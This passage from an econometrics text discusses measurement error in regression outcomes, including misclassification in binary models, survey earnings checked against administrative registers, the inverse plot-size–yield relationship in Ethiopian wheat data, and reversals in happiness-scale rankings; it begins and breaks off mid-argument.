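Part of the curvature may also be real. If a share c of it is, so that m*(x) = x + c(x² − 2/3), the mean squared error is 2c²/9 for the line and 2(1 − c)²/9 for the flexible fit. Adding the curve therefore reduces this error only if more than half of the curvature is real, and the regression data do not determine c. They are consistent with any function m*, because an outcome error with mean m(x) − m*(x) at each x would produce the same recorded averages.

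### Misclassification as a floor and a ceiling

Yes-or-no outcomes seem to offer a way around this limit, because misclassification changes their probabilities in a particular way. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied mistakes whose rates depend on the true answer but not on the predictors. Let F(x′β) be the probability of a true yes. Here x′β, the index, is a weighted sum of the predictors, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution in a probit model. A recorded yes is either a true yes that the survey recorded correctly or a true no that it recorded wrongly, so

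P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − a0 − a1)F(x′β) + a0

The recorded probability always lies between a0 and 1 − a1. Hausman and colleagues estimate a0, a1 and β together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Estimated rates clearly above zero are evidence of misclassification, and getting this evidence apparently doesn't require a second measurement of anyone's outcome.

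The method requires a0 + a1 to be below 1. If the sum is 1, a true no is as likely as a true yes to be recorded as a yes, so the records contain no information. If the sum is above 1, every effect changes sign. For a symmetric curve such as the normal, rates of 0.06 and 0.31 with coefficients β give the same recorded probabilities as rates of 0.69 and 0.94 with coefficients −β. Both sets of values fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the sum is below 1. Hausman considers this a relatively weak condition.

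The main application was to job changes in the Current Population Survey. The probit model with misclassification gave precise estimates of 6 per cent for a0, the share of stayers recorded as changing jobs, and 31 per cent for a1, the share of changers recorded as staying. Many of the other coefficients changed by large amounts. At these rates, if 100 people in 1,000 really changed jobs, the survey would record a change for 69 of them and for 54 of the 900 who stayed, so 44 per cent of the recorded changes would be false.

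A linear probability model fits a straight line to the zeros and ones, so its slope is a change in probability. Meyer and Mittag (2014) show in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* that constant error rates multiply this slope by 1 − a0 − a1, which is 0.63 for the job-change rates. If the true probability of a job change is 10 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in another, the recorded probabilities are 12.3 and 18.6 per cent, so the 10-point difference shrinks to 6.3 points.

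Hausman reports simulations in which misclassification of as little as 2 per cent led to significant bias, even in large samples. In a linear probability model, setting both misclassification rates at 2 per cent would shrink an effect by only 4 per cent. A probit model is more sensitive because it converts probabilities into positions on the normal curve, and a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 moves the position a long way. Someone with an index of −3 has a true probability of about 0.1 per cent. With both rates at 2 per cent, the recorded probability is about 2.1 per cent, which corresponds to an index of about −2.0. An index of −1 would move only to about −0.95.

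### Why the rates depend on the assumed curve

The job-change estimates come from X and Y alone, so they depend on an assumption about the shape of F. If F were replaced by a straight line, the rates could not be estimated from the data. Suppose the true probability is 0.20 + 0.10x and the rates are 0.06 and 0.31. The recorded probability is then 0.186 + 0.063x, which is also a straight line. Perfect records would look the same if the true probability were 0.186 + 0.063x.

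The data limit the misclassification rates a0 and a1, because recorded probabilities must lie between a0 and 1 − a1. If x runs from 0 to 5, the recorded probability runs from 0.186 to 0.501, so a0 is at most 0.186 and a1 at most 0.499. A one-unit increase in x could therefore raise the true probability by anywhere from 6.3 to 20 percentage points.

Assuming a normal curve narrows such a range to a single value. The curve must approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so if recorded probabilities level off at 0.06 and 0.69, the analyst must attribute the gaps to misclassification. But the floor and ceiling might be real. Perhaps 6 per cent of the people who would otherwise have stayed lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the predictors, such as a plant closure, and 31 per cent of those who would otherwise have left can't find a vacancy. In that case the survey has recorded every answer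 correctly, and the true probability is 0.06 + 0.63F(x′β). An analyst who adjusted for misclassification would turn a true effect of 6.3 percentage points into one of 10.

When a general test of functional form rejects a model of the recorded probabilities, it shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what. Ramalho and Ramalho (2012), in *Alternative Versions of the RESET Test for Binary Response Index Models*, ran RESET, which adds powers of the fitted index to the model, on simulated yes-or-no data. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times, mostly with samples of 500 and 5,000. The test could detect a wrong curve, but it could also detect misclassified outcomes when the curve was right. It also responded to omitted predictors, unequal scatter, errors in the predictors and samples that over-represented one of the two answers. For misclassification, the best versions of RESET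 were roughly as powerful as a test designed to detect it.

To answer the objection that they had assumed the curve, Hausman and colleagues also used a semiparametric method, which does not require a specific F. It begins with maximum rank correlation, which chooses the coefficients that best rank people with a recorded yes above people with a recorded no. This works for any increasing F, provided that a0 + a1 is below 1. Isotonic regression then fits the best curve that never falls as the index rises. The low end of this curve estimates a0, and the high end estimates 1 − a1. According to Hausman, the rates from this method were quite similar to those from the probit model, so the normal curve probably did not create them.

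However, the ends of the curve give the misclassification rates only if the data include some people whose true probability of moving is close to 0 and others whose true probability is close to 1. Some workers are probably almost certain to keep their jobs, but age, pay and occupation are less likely to make a move almost certain. If the highest true probability were 0.8 and a1 were 0.15, the curve would end at about 0.69, the same height as if the highest probability were 1 and a1 were 0.31. The method would also count a real floor on the probability of moving, such as one due to plant closures, as misclassification.

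Meyer and Mittag could check estimated rates against actual ones because they had linked survey answers about food stamps, an American welfare benefit, to administrative records. In one survey, the corrected probit estimate of a1 was 0.61, but the actual rate was 0.26. In another, the estimate was 0.00 and the actual rate was 0.39. The 0.61 estimate had a standard error of only about 0.02, so the precision of the job-change estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate.

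The food-stamp errors were related to the predictors, which violates the assumption of constant error rates. But the correction also did badly when Meyer and Mittag replaced the actual errors with random ones. In further simulations, they found that a non-normal disturbance alone did little harm, while an omitted variable correlated with the predictors caused large bias, so they doubt that a semiparametric version would solve the problem. These results show that the exact shape of F is less of a worry in practice, but also that the estimated error rates can reflect other faults in the model.

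### An unknown reporting function

For outcomes with many possible values, Breunig and Martin (2021), in *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable*, make a weaker assumption than a known curve. They let h(y) stand for the average report among people whose true outcome is y, and allow h to be almost any function that does not fall as y rises. With mean-reverting error, h rises by less than one unit for each unit of the truth. With rounding, it rises in steps. The true outcomes at a given x are m*(x) plus the disturbance, and averaging h over the disturbance gives

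m(x) = H(m*(x))

where H is an unknown, strictly increasing function. A regression with nonclassical outcome error is therefore equivalent to a regression with an unknown link function, which is a function that connects the quantity of interest to the recorded average. (F plays this role in a probit model, but there the analyst assumes its shape.)

The equivalence holds only if the predictor affects the average report solely through the true outcome. For example, schooling fails this condition if educated people exaggerate more than others with the same earnings. The disturbance must also be independent of the predictor, because H could still change with x if the disturbance merely had mean zero at each x. Finally, at least one predictor must vary continuously. Econometricians impose similar conditions on what they call a special regressor. Breunig and Martin also allow for control variables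 that affect the reports directly, so H can differ with the controls.

These assumptions rule out World B, where the error depends directly on X. World B also has true averages of −1 and 0 with the same recorded average, −2/3, which is impossible if H is strictly increasing. But the assumptions do not determine how curved the true relationship is. If the recorded averages are 1, 4 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3, the true averages could be 1, 4 and 9 with accurate reports, or 1, 2 and 3 with H(t) = t².

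The data identify m* only up to an increasing transformation. This is enough to determine the direction of an effect and the ratio of two effects, but not their sizes. The ratio is recoverable because H rescales both effects by the same factor at any given point. If recorded earnings rise twice as fast with schooling as with experience, so do true earnings.

To recover sizes, Breunig and Martin add two assumptions. The first is that the effects of at least two predictors add up, so neither effect depends on the value of the other predictor. Suppose m* = x₁ + x₂, with both predictors positive, and H(t) = t². The recorded averages then contain the product term 2x₁x₂, and the analyst can undo H by finding the transformation that removes this term, here the square root. The second assumption is that reports are right on average at two values of the predictors with different true averages, which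 fixes the origin and the scale. Both assumptions have to come from outside the data. If schooling and experience do reinforce each other, an analyst who assumes that they don't will wrongly attribute the interaction to misreporting.

Breunig and Martin tried the method on beliefs about share prices in a German household survey from 2017. Interviewers showed each respondent two randomly drawn yearly returns of the DAX, the main German share index, and then asked how the index would change over the next year. Without a correction for measurement error, the estimated effects of the two returns on the stated beliefs differed noticeably. The corrected estimates were similar for both returns and levelled off as the returns rose, which Breunig and Martin find closer to economic intuition.

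The random draw makes the returns independent of the disturbance, but it does not guarantee that the returns affect reports only through beliefs. A respondent who has just seen a return of 100 per cent may name a higher number without expecting more. Nobody knows the true beliefs, so intuition is the only check on the result. Also, 306 of the 1,084 people interviewed did not answer the question.

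### A predictor known to have no effect

An analyst can separate m from m* most directly by knowing part of m* in advance. If the analyst knows that a predictor is unrelated to the true outcome, then m* is the same at every value of that predictor, and any variation in m with that predictor must come from the outcome error. In the earlier algebra, the estimated slope of such a predictor is λ, its direct effect on the report, so the analyst can use the slope to measure the error.

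Suppose a survey firm assigns interviewers to respondents at random. Respondents report average earnings of $42,000 to one interviewer and $39,000 to another. An interviewer cannot change what someone earned last year, so apart from chance, the $3,000 gap is a difference in outcome error. At least one of the averages must be wrong by $1,500 or more. The gap does not show which one, and any error common to both averages cancels out.

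Random assignment is essential here. If the firm had sent the interviewers to different regions, true earnings might differ between the two groups even though neither interviewer affected them.

The same approach could help distinguish World A from World B. Suppose the firm gives a random half of the sample a new questionnaire, and the averages from the new version lie on the line x while those from the old version still curve. At least one version must be wrong. If the analyst knows that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one at every value of X, the old one must contain errors, which rules out World A.

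For yes-or-no outcomes, knowing the misclassification rates can be enough to remove most of the bias. Meyer and Mittag found this when they simulated random errors and gave the probit model the correct rates instead of estimating them. But an analyst normally has to get those rates from validation data.

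## Reported outcomes checked against better measurements

Economists have matched people's stated earnings to their employers' reports, and agricultural researchers have weighed samples of wheat from harvests that farmers later recalled from memory. With such validation data, an analyst can run the same regression with each measure as the outcome. The difference between the two slopes is the bias from misreporting if any error in the better measure is unrelated to the predictors.

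### Earnings reports and employers' records

In a record-linkage study, researchers ask people about their earnings, find the same people in a government register, and subtract the registered figure from the reported one, usually in logarithms. Most of these studies assume the register is correct.

In *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (1991), John Bound and Alan Krueger checked earnings reported in the Current Population Survey of 1977 and 1978 against better measurements. They found errors that were mean-reverting and persisted from one year to the next. In 1994, Bound and three colleagues found similar errors in another American survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Jörn-Steffen Pischke suggested in 1995 that people leave out temporary changes in pay that they hardly noticed. People who report their usual pay instead will overstate their earnings for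 an unusually bad year and understate them for an unusually good one.

*Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (Thurow, 2025) uses a more recent link between survey and register data. The panel, a long-running household survey, asks for gross earnings in the month before the interview. The register contains the average daily pay that employers reported for social insurance, and an employer who misreports can be fined up to €50,000. Thurow restricted the sample so that both figures referred to gross monthly pay from the main job, without other monetary benefits.

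At all levels of earnings, people on average reported lower earnings than their employers did. The error was negatively related to registered earnings, and the share of people who over-reported fell as earnings rose. Thurow notes that this does not clearly fit the usual description of mean reversion, in which low earners over-report. A constant shortfall changes only a regression's intercept, so the relationship between the error and earnings matters more when estimating a slope.

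Researchers often summarize such comparisons with a reliability ratio. The version that allows for nonclassical error is Cov(Y, Y*) / Var(Y), the factor that multiplies a slope when reported earnings are the predictor. Bound and Krueger's ratios were 0.82 for men and 0.92 for women. Thurow's were above 0.94, at the top of the range in earlier studies, so the bias should be small when reported earnings are the only predictor.

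The reliability ratio is much less informative about regressions in which earnings are the outcome. If the error depends on the predictors only through true earnings, it multiplies the slope by Cov(Y, Y*) / Var(Y*), which is 1 + δ in the earlier notation. This factor can differ a lot from the reliability ratio. In the earlier example, the respondents who reported their best guess have a reliability ratio of exactly 1, but their δ is −0.2, so the factor is 0.8.

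Caliendo and colleagues (2024) ran regressions on both measures in the same linked German data and, according to Thurow, found that the two estimates of the return to education differed.

Reported changes in earnings are less reliable than reported levels. True earnings are similar from one year to the next, so subtracting last year's figure removes most of the real variation but not the reporting errors. Suppose the reliability ratio is 0.94 in each year, true earnings have a correlation of 0.9 between years, and the errors are classical and unrelated across years. The ratio for the change is only about 0.61. If errors persist between years, they partly cancel and the ratio is higher.

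The linked sample may also differ from the rest of the survey. Researchers could link only respondents who consented, and Thurow found that consent was related to observed characteristics. The register leaves out the self-employed. An analyst who estimates δ from the linked sample and applies it to the whole survey assumes that everyone else misreports the same way.

### When the record is wrong

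Kapteyn and Ypma (2007) questioned the assumption that register data are error-free. Using Swedish data, they allowed for errors in both the survey answers and the administrative data, including cases where a respondent was matched to someone else's record. They concluded that the survey was the more reliable source and found no evidence of mean reversion.

Wrong links can create apparent mean reversion. Suppose every respondent reports their earnings accurately, but 5 per cent are linked to the record of a stranger drawn at random from the same population. If the stranger earns a lot, the respondent seems to have understated their earnings, and if the stranger earns little, the respondent seems to have overstated them. A regression of the apparent error on registered earnings then has a slope of −0.05. Random errors in the register have a similar effect, because a record that is too high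 makes the respondent's answer look too low.

This could explain part of the mean reversion in the American studies. Christopher Bollinger reanalysed Bound and Krueger's data in 1998 and found that much of it came from a small share of people with low registered earnings who reported far more. Some of them may have exaggerated, but wrongly linked records or pay missing from the register would produce the same pattern.

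Kapteyn and Ypma's conclusion has its own weakness because it depends on a model that assumes the various errors are jointly normally distributed. Jenkins and Rios-Avila found in 2020 that some of the results were sensitive to the share of observations assumed to be free of error. In 2023 they extended the model, applied it to British data and again found the survey more reliable. Bingley and Martinello (2014) found classical error in reported income in a survey linked to Danish registers, with low reliability ratios of 0.55 to 0.68. Mean reversion is therefore a common finding in linked earnings data, but its size is uncertain and it may not occur everywhere.

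Wrong links between survey and administrative records cannot plausibly explain the large errors in some yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of people receive a benefit, everyone answers correctly, and 5 per cent of the links are wrong. Then 4.5 per cent of registered recipients will appear to deny receiving the benefit. In the two food-stamp surveys that Meyer and Mittag linked to administrative records, the shares of registered recipients who appeared to do so were 26 and 39 per cent. With the same 10 per cent receipt rate and correct answers, about 29 and 43 per cent of the links would have to be wrong to produce those shares.

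Regressions of the two earnings measures on schooling are less sensitive to a faulty register than the correlation between the apparent error and the record. Random mistakes in registered earnings leave the slope on schooling unchanged if they are unrelated to schooling. If 5 per cent of the links are wrong, a true slope of 0.10 becomes 0.095. An analyst can therefore learn more about the bias in a slope by comparing the two regressions.

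### Why small plots seemed more productive

In low- and middle-income countries, small farms and plots often appear to produce more per hectare than large ones. Alexander Chayanov documented this in Russia in 1926, and Amartya Sen studied it in India in the 1960s. Economists call it the inverse size–productivity relationship. It puzzled them because, if farmers could freely hire labour and rent land, both should go where they are most productive, and the difference in output per hectare should shrink.

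Some explanations start from markets that work badly. A family that cannot find paid work elsewhere may put extra labour into its own small plot, while the owner of a large farm has to hire and supervise workers. Another explanation is that small plots have better soil, which most surveys measure poorly. Small plots also have more edge for their area, and Bevis and Barrett suggested that crops grow better at the edges, partly because they get more light but mainly because farmers can see them better.

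Supporters of land reform have often relied on the inverse relationship between farm size and yield. If small farms produce more per hectare, dividing large ones could raise output as well as spread ownership. The relationship has also served as evidence that rural markets fail and that governments should intervene.

Most of this evidence came from farmers' own reports of their harvests and land size. *Correlated Non-Classical Measurement Errors, ‘Second Best’ Policy Inference* (Abay, Abate and colleagues, 2018) tested how well the evidence holds up when better measurements replace both reports.

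### Wheat plots in Ethiopia

The study sampled 504 farmers in 36 Ethiopian villages and chose one wheat plot for each. At harvest in late 2013, experts from the national statistical agency measured the plots by the compass-and-rope method, which computes the area from the length of each side and the angle at each corner. They also made a crop cut by harvesting a random square of 4 by 4 metres, weighing the grain and scaling the result up to the whole plot. Interviewers asked the farmers about the same plots a few months later.

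The experts completed crop cuts on 382 plots. Of the other 122 farmers, 110 had already harvested, seven had no wheat plot that season and five could not be found. Abay and colleagues found no significant relationship between missing crop cuts and household or plot characteristics.

The table gives averages by measured plot size. Harvests are in quintals of 100 kilograms.

| Measured size (hectares) | Reported area | Measured area | Area error | Reported harvest | Crop-cut harvest | Harvest error |
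|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.08 | +150% | 9.1 | 2.6 | +250% |
| 0.125–0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | +63% | 13.9 | 5.6 | +148% |
| 0.25–0.375 | 0.38 | 0.30 | +27% | 16.3 | 7.7 | +111% |
| 0.375–0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | +5% | 19.1 | 11.7 | +63% |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 | +3% | 26.1 | 13.6 | +91% |
| 0.75–1 | 0.64 | 0.85 | −25% | 24.2 | 21.8 | +10% |
| Over 1 | 1.22 | 1.70 | −28% | 46.5 | 32.2 | +44% |

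Farmers overstated the area of small plots and understated that of large ones. They overstated harvests in every size group, but by the largest percentage on the smallest plots. Rounding probably explains some of this. Many farmers think of land in oxen days, the area a pair of oxen can plough in a day, or about a quarter of a hectare. Reported areas cluster at half an oxen day and one oxen day, so a farmer with 0.08 hectares may round up to half an oxen day, or 0.125 hectares. Reported harvests cluster too, because farmers count sacks of 50 to 100 kilograms. Rounding is not the whole explanation, however. In an earlier draft of *Correlated Non-Classical Measurement Errors, ‘Second Best’ Policy Inference*, Barrett, Abay and colleagues compared plots with the same reported area and found that their measured areas were spread unevenly around the reported figure, which simple rounding up and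 down would not produce.

Abay and colleagues then regressed the logarithm of yield (harvest divided by area) on the logarithm of area. A slope of −0.1 means that a plot that is 1 per cent larger has a yield about 0.1 per cent lower. They estimated the slope with each combination of measures, first controlling only for the village and then also for household characteristics, soil and the shape of the plot. The last column is calculated from the slopes with village controls.

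| Harvest | Area | Slope, village controls | Slope, all controls | Yield if the plot is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop cut | Measured | −0.083 | −0.104 | 6% lower |
| Reported | Measured | −0.679 | −0.668 | 38% lower |
| Crop cut | Reported | −0.410 | −0.579 | 25% lower |
| Reported | Reported | −0.154 | −0.187 | 10% lower |

Every slope in the table is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level except the −0.104 in the first row. According to these estimates, replacing only one of the two reports with a better measurement gives a worse answer than replacing neither.

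### How the errors enter the yield regression

The logarithm of yield is the logarithm of the harvest minus the logarithm of area. Writing P for the log harvest and A for the log area, whichever measures the analyst uses, the slope of yield on area is

Cov(P − A, A) / Var(A) = Cov(P, A) / Var(A) − 1

The yield slope is therefore one less than the slope of log harvest on log area. It is zero when harvests rise in proportion to area. Let Y* and X* be the true log harvest and log area, and let β be the yield slope for these true values, so that the harvest slope is 1 + β. The reported values are Y = Y* + u and X = X* + w.

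If the analyst measures the area but relies on the farmer for the harvest, the slope is

β + Cov(u, X*) / Var(X*)

This is the earlier formula for an outcome error related to a predictor. In the Ethiopian data, regressing the harvest error on measured log area gives a slope of −0.596, and adding this to −0.083 gives the estimated −0.679.

Abay and colleagues also consider a harvest error that depends only on the true harvest, u = δY* plus random noise. They give the resulting slope as (1 + δ)β and conclude that mean-reverting error weakens an inverse relationship and cannot create one. Direct substitution gives a different result. The reported harvest has a slope of (1 + δ)(1 + β), and subtracting one leaves

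(1 + δ)(1 + β) − 1 = β + δ(1 + β)

Suppose yields are the same on all plots, so β is zero, and δ is −0.5. A plot 1 per cent larger then has a harvest 1 per cent larger, but the farmer reports only 0.5 per cent more. The reported yield falls by about 0.5 per cent, so the error creates an inverse relationship between plot size and reported yield. The earlier conclusion that δ cannot create an effect still holds for the harvest itself, but a yield slope of zero corresponds to a harvest slope of one, which mean-reverting error reduces.

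With the Ethiopian estimates of δ = −0.656 and β = −0.083, the corrected formula gives −0.685, close to the estimated −0.679, while (1 + δ)β gives −0.03. The December 2017 draft by Barrett and colleagues contains the same mistake.

Error in the area affects both sides of the regression. If the harvest is accurate and the area error is unrelated to the disturbance in the harvest, the slope is

(1 + β) × Cov(X*, X) / Var(X) − 1

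Suppose true yields are constant and a fifth of the variance of reported log area is random noise. The slope of log measured yield on reported log area is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Overstating a plot's area makes it look both larger and less productive, and understating it does the reverse. George Borjas called this division bias in a 1980 study of wages computed as earnings divided by hours worked.

The 2018 paper instead concludes that classical error in area pulls the slope toward zero, because its formula omits the noise that yield and area share. Yao and Bellemare (2025) point out in *A Fool's Errand?* that even classical error in area biases the slope when area is also the denominator of the outcome. The slope can therefore still be biased when a measuring device removes the systematic error in area but leaves random noise.

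The area error can also distort the estimated effects of other predictors. When Abay and colleagues divided the crop-cut harvest by reported area, each extra corner of a plot appeared to raise the yield by about 7 per cent. With measured area, the estimate was 1 per cent and statistically insignificant. The crop-cut harvest is the yield in the sample square multiplied by the measured area, so dividing it by reported area inflates the yield of plots whose size the farmer understated. If plots with more corners tend to be larger than their owners report, extra corners will appear to raise yields.

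### When two errors offset each other

Suppose a farmer harvests 3 quintals from 0.1 hectares, a yield of 30 quintals per hectare, but reports 6 quintals from 0.2 hectares. Both figures are double their true values, so the reported yield is still correct. If a survey team measures the plot but keeps the reported harvest, the calculated yield rises to 60. If farmers overreport both figures mainly on small plots, measuring the area more accurately will make those plots look much more productive than they are.

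In the Ethiopian data, among plots of the same measured size, a 1 per cent larger overstatement of area goes with a 0.36 per cent larger overstatement of the harvest, so the two errors partly offset each other. Abay and colleagues compare this result to the theory of the second best, which holds that removing one market distortion can reduce efficiency if another remains.

The algebra supports this as a possibility, but the estimate of −0.154 for two reported measures is hard to reconcile with the other Ethiopian results. Replacing crop-cut harvests with reported ones, with reported area in both regressions, changes the slope by Cov(u, X) / Var(X). To move it from −0.410 to −0.154, this ratio has to be +0.256. The paper's other regressions allow a separate calculation:

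1. A regression of the harvest error on the area error has a slope of 0.623. When measured area is added as a predictor, the slopes are 0.362 on the area error and −0.397 on measured area.
2. The area error has a slope of −0.550 on measured area. If the variance of measured log area within villages is set to 1, the two slopes on the area error in the first step are consistent only if the variance of the area error is (0.397 × 0.550) / (0.623 − 0.362), or about 0.84.
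3. The covariance of the harvest error with reported area is then −0.596 + 0.623 × 0.84, or about −0.07. The variance of reported area is 1 + 0.84 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.74.
4. The ratio is therefore about −0.10, and the slope with two reported measures should be about −0.51.

The averages also look inconsistent. For the same 488 farmers, the average reported harvest is 21.05 quintals and the average reported area is 0.42 hectares, a ratio of about 50 quintals per hectare. But the average reported yield is 30.7. If reported yields fell as reported area rose, the ratio of the averages would be lower than the average yield, but it is much higher. Perhaps the last regression used a yield based on different harvest figures.

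If the slope with two reported measures is about −0.51, measuring only the area still increases the bias, giving −0.68, while measuring only the harvest reduces it slightly, giving −0.41. *Correlated non-classical measurement errors, ‘Second best’ policy inference*, the 2019 journal version, reports in its abstract that correcting either variable alone significantly increases the bias, and that correcting neither gives a slope statistically indistinguishable from the one with two good measures. The claim about correcting one variable is doubtful for the harvest, and the claim about correcting neither would probably fail if the slope were −0.51. The abstract also describes simulations in which correcting one variable is inadvisable over a fairly wide range of conditions when the errors are large and correlated, a result that does not depend on the Ethiopian estimate.

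A survey team that can afford only one good measurement therefore cannot assume that it will help. The team can first take both measurements on a small subsample and estimate the slope for all four combinations, then decide what to measure in the full survey.

### Other studies with better measures

Studies that improved only the measurement of area disagree. Carletto, Savastano and Zezza (2013) and Burke and colleagues (2023) found that the inverse relationship became stronger when they replaced reported areas with GPS measurements, while Carletto, Gourlay and Winters (2015) found that it became weaker. Both results are consistent with the algebra. Better area measurement removes random noise, which makes the slope less negative, but it also removes the part of the area error that had offset the harvest error.

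Studies with better harvest measures agree more closely. Desiere and Jolliffe (2018) found no inverse relationship when they used crop cuts. Abay and colleagues describe this result as the relationship disappearing, while Yao and Bellemare say it became positive. Gourlay, Kilic and Lobell found that the relationship disappeared with crop cuts on farms in Uganda, where they also estimated yields from satellite images. Ayalew and colleagues (2023) used crop cuts and found a negative but statistically insignificant slope.

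These studies all suggest that misreported harvests account for much of the traditional result. Abay and colleagues note that harvest error was much more strongly related to plot size in their data than in those of Desiere and Jolliffe or Gourlay and colleagues, so −0.60 may be an unusually large bias.

### Errors in the crop cut

A crop cut is also an estimate. The sample square covers 16 square metres, while the average plot in the Ethiopian study covers about 3,700, so the survey team multiplies the weight of the grain by about 230. If the square falls on an unusually good or bad patch, the estimated total is too high or too low. This noise makes reported harvests look more mean-reverting than they are, just as random mistakes in an earnings register do, so some of the −0.656 estimate for δ may come from noise in the crop cuts. The slope of the harvest error on plot size, −0.596, is more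 reliable because chance variation between patches is unrelated to plot size.

An error related to plot size would be more serious. If crops grow better at the edges, squares placed in the middle will understate the yield, especially on small plots, where more of the land is near an edge. The crop cuts would then hide a real inverse relationship. In the Ethiopian data, the average distance from the square to the nearest edge was 25.8 metres. On a square plot of average size, the centre is only 30 metres from an edge, and a random point is about 10 metres away on average. Either the squares tended to be near the middle, or the distance variable measures something else. Abay and colleagues added the distance to their regression and found no significant effect on yield, which is some evidence against a strong edge effect.

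Farmers may also report the grain that reached the store, whereas a crop cut estimates the grain standing in the field. Losses during harvesting would make the farmers' figures lower, so they cannot explain why reported harvests were 95 per cent higher on average.

Errors in measured area are probably a smaller problem. In the compass-and-rope method, the measured sides should end where they began, and the gap averaged about 1 per cent. GPS is cheaper but can be imprecise on small plots, where an error of a given size matters most. Dividing the crop-cut harvest by the measured area also cancels the area, leaving the yield of the sample square. Yao and Bellemare recommend crop cuts of sample squares for this reason.

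### What remains of the inverse relationship

Abay and colleagues' conclusion that the inverse relationship vanishes with accurate measures is stronger than their estimates support. With village controls, the slope is −0.083 with a standard error of 0.040, which is statistically significant. With all controls, it is −0.104 with a standard error of 0.062. This second estimate is further from zero but not statistically significant, because it is less precise. Its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.02, which is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one but rules out a slope anywhere near −0.68.

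Yao and Bellemare question whether zero is the right benchmark for the slope. Economists often treat a negative slope as evidence against constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output. But plots of different sizes usually differ in more than land. Suppose returns are constant, and 1 per cent more labour on the same land raises output by 0.4 per cent. If labour per hectare falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in plot size, yield falls by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per cent, about the same as the Ethiopian estimate. The inverse relationship would then be real, but would reflect how farmers use labour rather than a disadvantage of size.

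Adding labour to the regression would solve the problem only if the analyst also measured every other input and the productivity of those inputs were unrelated to plot size. Yao and Bellemare consider these conditions practically impossible to meet. Their claim that the part of the slope due to input use can never be zero is too strong, because it is zero if farmers raise inputs in proportion to area, though there is no particular reason to expect that they do.

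The published record also likely exaggerates the relationship. In a meta-analysis, Yao and Bellemare found evidence of publication bias toward negative and significant slopes. The number of studies that find an inverse relationship is therefore weak evidence for it, especially since many relied on the same kind of farmer reports and could share the same error.

The difference between the estimates matters for land policy. If the slopes were causal, dividing a one-hectare plot into ten equal parts would raise its yield by about 21 per cent with a slope of −0.083, but would multiply it by almost five with a slope of −0.679. Neither slope measures the effect of a land reform, because the study compares plots, while land reform divides farms, and a farm can consist of many small plots. Farmers also adjust their labour and other inputs to the land they have, so Yao and Bellemare doubt that even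 randomly assigning plot sizes would isolate the effect of size.

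## Published results recomputed on other outcome scales

Happiness has no natural unit of measurement, but researchers can rerun a published regression with the outcome on a different numerical scale and check whether the conclusion holds. Economists have done this extensively for happiness surveys and for outcomes, such as earnings, that are sometimes zero.

### Why a new scale is a new question

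Replacing Y with log Y changes m, whereas adding x² to an equation only widens the model class. A regression of log Y describes the average of log Y at each x, which is not the logarithm of the average of Y and can rank groups differently. The logarithm changed m in this way in the earlier house-price example, although it seemed only to have fixed the equation's shape because the equation failed RESET in the original units and passed in logarithms.

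Suppose both workers at firm A earn $50,000, while the two workers at firm B earn $10,000 and $100,000. Firm B has the higher average, $55,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to dollars gives $50,000 for firm A and about $31,600 for firm B. Both calculations are correct. The plain average depends on total pay, while the average logarithm reflects proportional differences, so doubling the low salary raises it as much as doubling the high one.

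Pay is at least measured in an agreed unit, the dollar, whereas respondents in a happiness survey choose among ordered answers and the analyst assigns numbers to those answers.

### One set of answers, two rankings

Suppose a survey offers the answers low, middle and high. In group A, 20 per cent choose low, 40 per cent middle and 40 per cent high. In group B, the shares are 10, 60 and 30 per cent.

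| Scores for low, middle, high | Average in group A | Average in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Compared with group B, group A has 10 percentage points more of its people at low, 10 points more at high, and 20 points fewer at middle. A therefore has the higher average whenever the step from middle to high is larger than the step from low to middle. The answers contain no information about the size of these steps.

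Some rankings stay the same however the answers are scored. If a third group answered 10, 50 and 40 per cent, it would be ahead of B on every scale that rises from low to high, because it has at least as large a share of people above each dividing line, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The ranking of medians also stays the same, since stretching a scale does not change who is in the middle. But the median answer is "middle" in both A and B, so medians cannot rank these two groups, and comparing medians ignores how happy the happiest people are.

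### Why unequal spread defeats the ordered probit

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that survey answers about happiness almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes their set-up as one in which everyone converts happiness into an answer using the same increasing reporting function. A reversal occurs when the ranking of the two groups' average happiness depends on which function produced the data.

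Their conditions are stricter than dominance in the answers, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. With three possible answers, we can rank A ahead of B without assuming anything about the distribution of happiness only if the answers meet three conditions. Nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, since those people could be unhappier than everyone in B. Nobody in B chooses the highest answer. The share of A choosing the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one, since A's middle group could be barely above the lower boundary and B's just below the upper one. No real survey is likely to meet these conditions.

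Researchers usually avoid this problem with an ordered probit model, which treats happiness as a continuous quantity h, normally distributed in each group, with cut-offs that divide it into the recorded answers. If h has the same variance in both groups, one distribution is the other shifted along the scale. The group with the higher mean then has a larger share of people above every level of h, so its mean stays higher under any increasing transformation of h.

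If the variances differ, the group with the higher mean has fewer people above some levels, and a transformation that stretches that part of the scale can reverse the ranking. Take the two groups above and place the cut-offs at 0 and 1. The answers in group A imply a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.91, and those in group B imply 0.71 and 0.55, so A is ahead. Now replace h with −e^(ch), where c is negative. This still rises with h, but in ever smaller steps. Its mean is −exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h, and the two groups tie when

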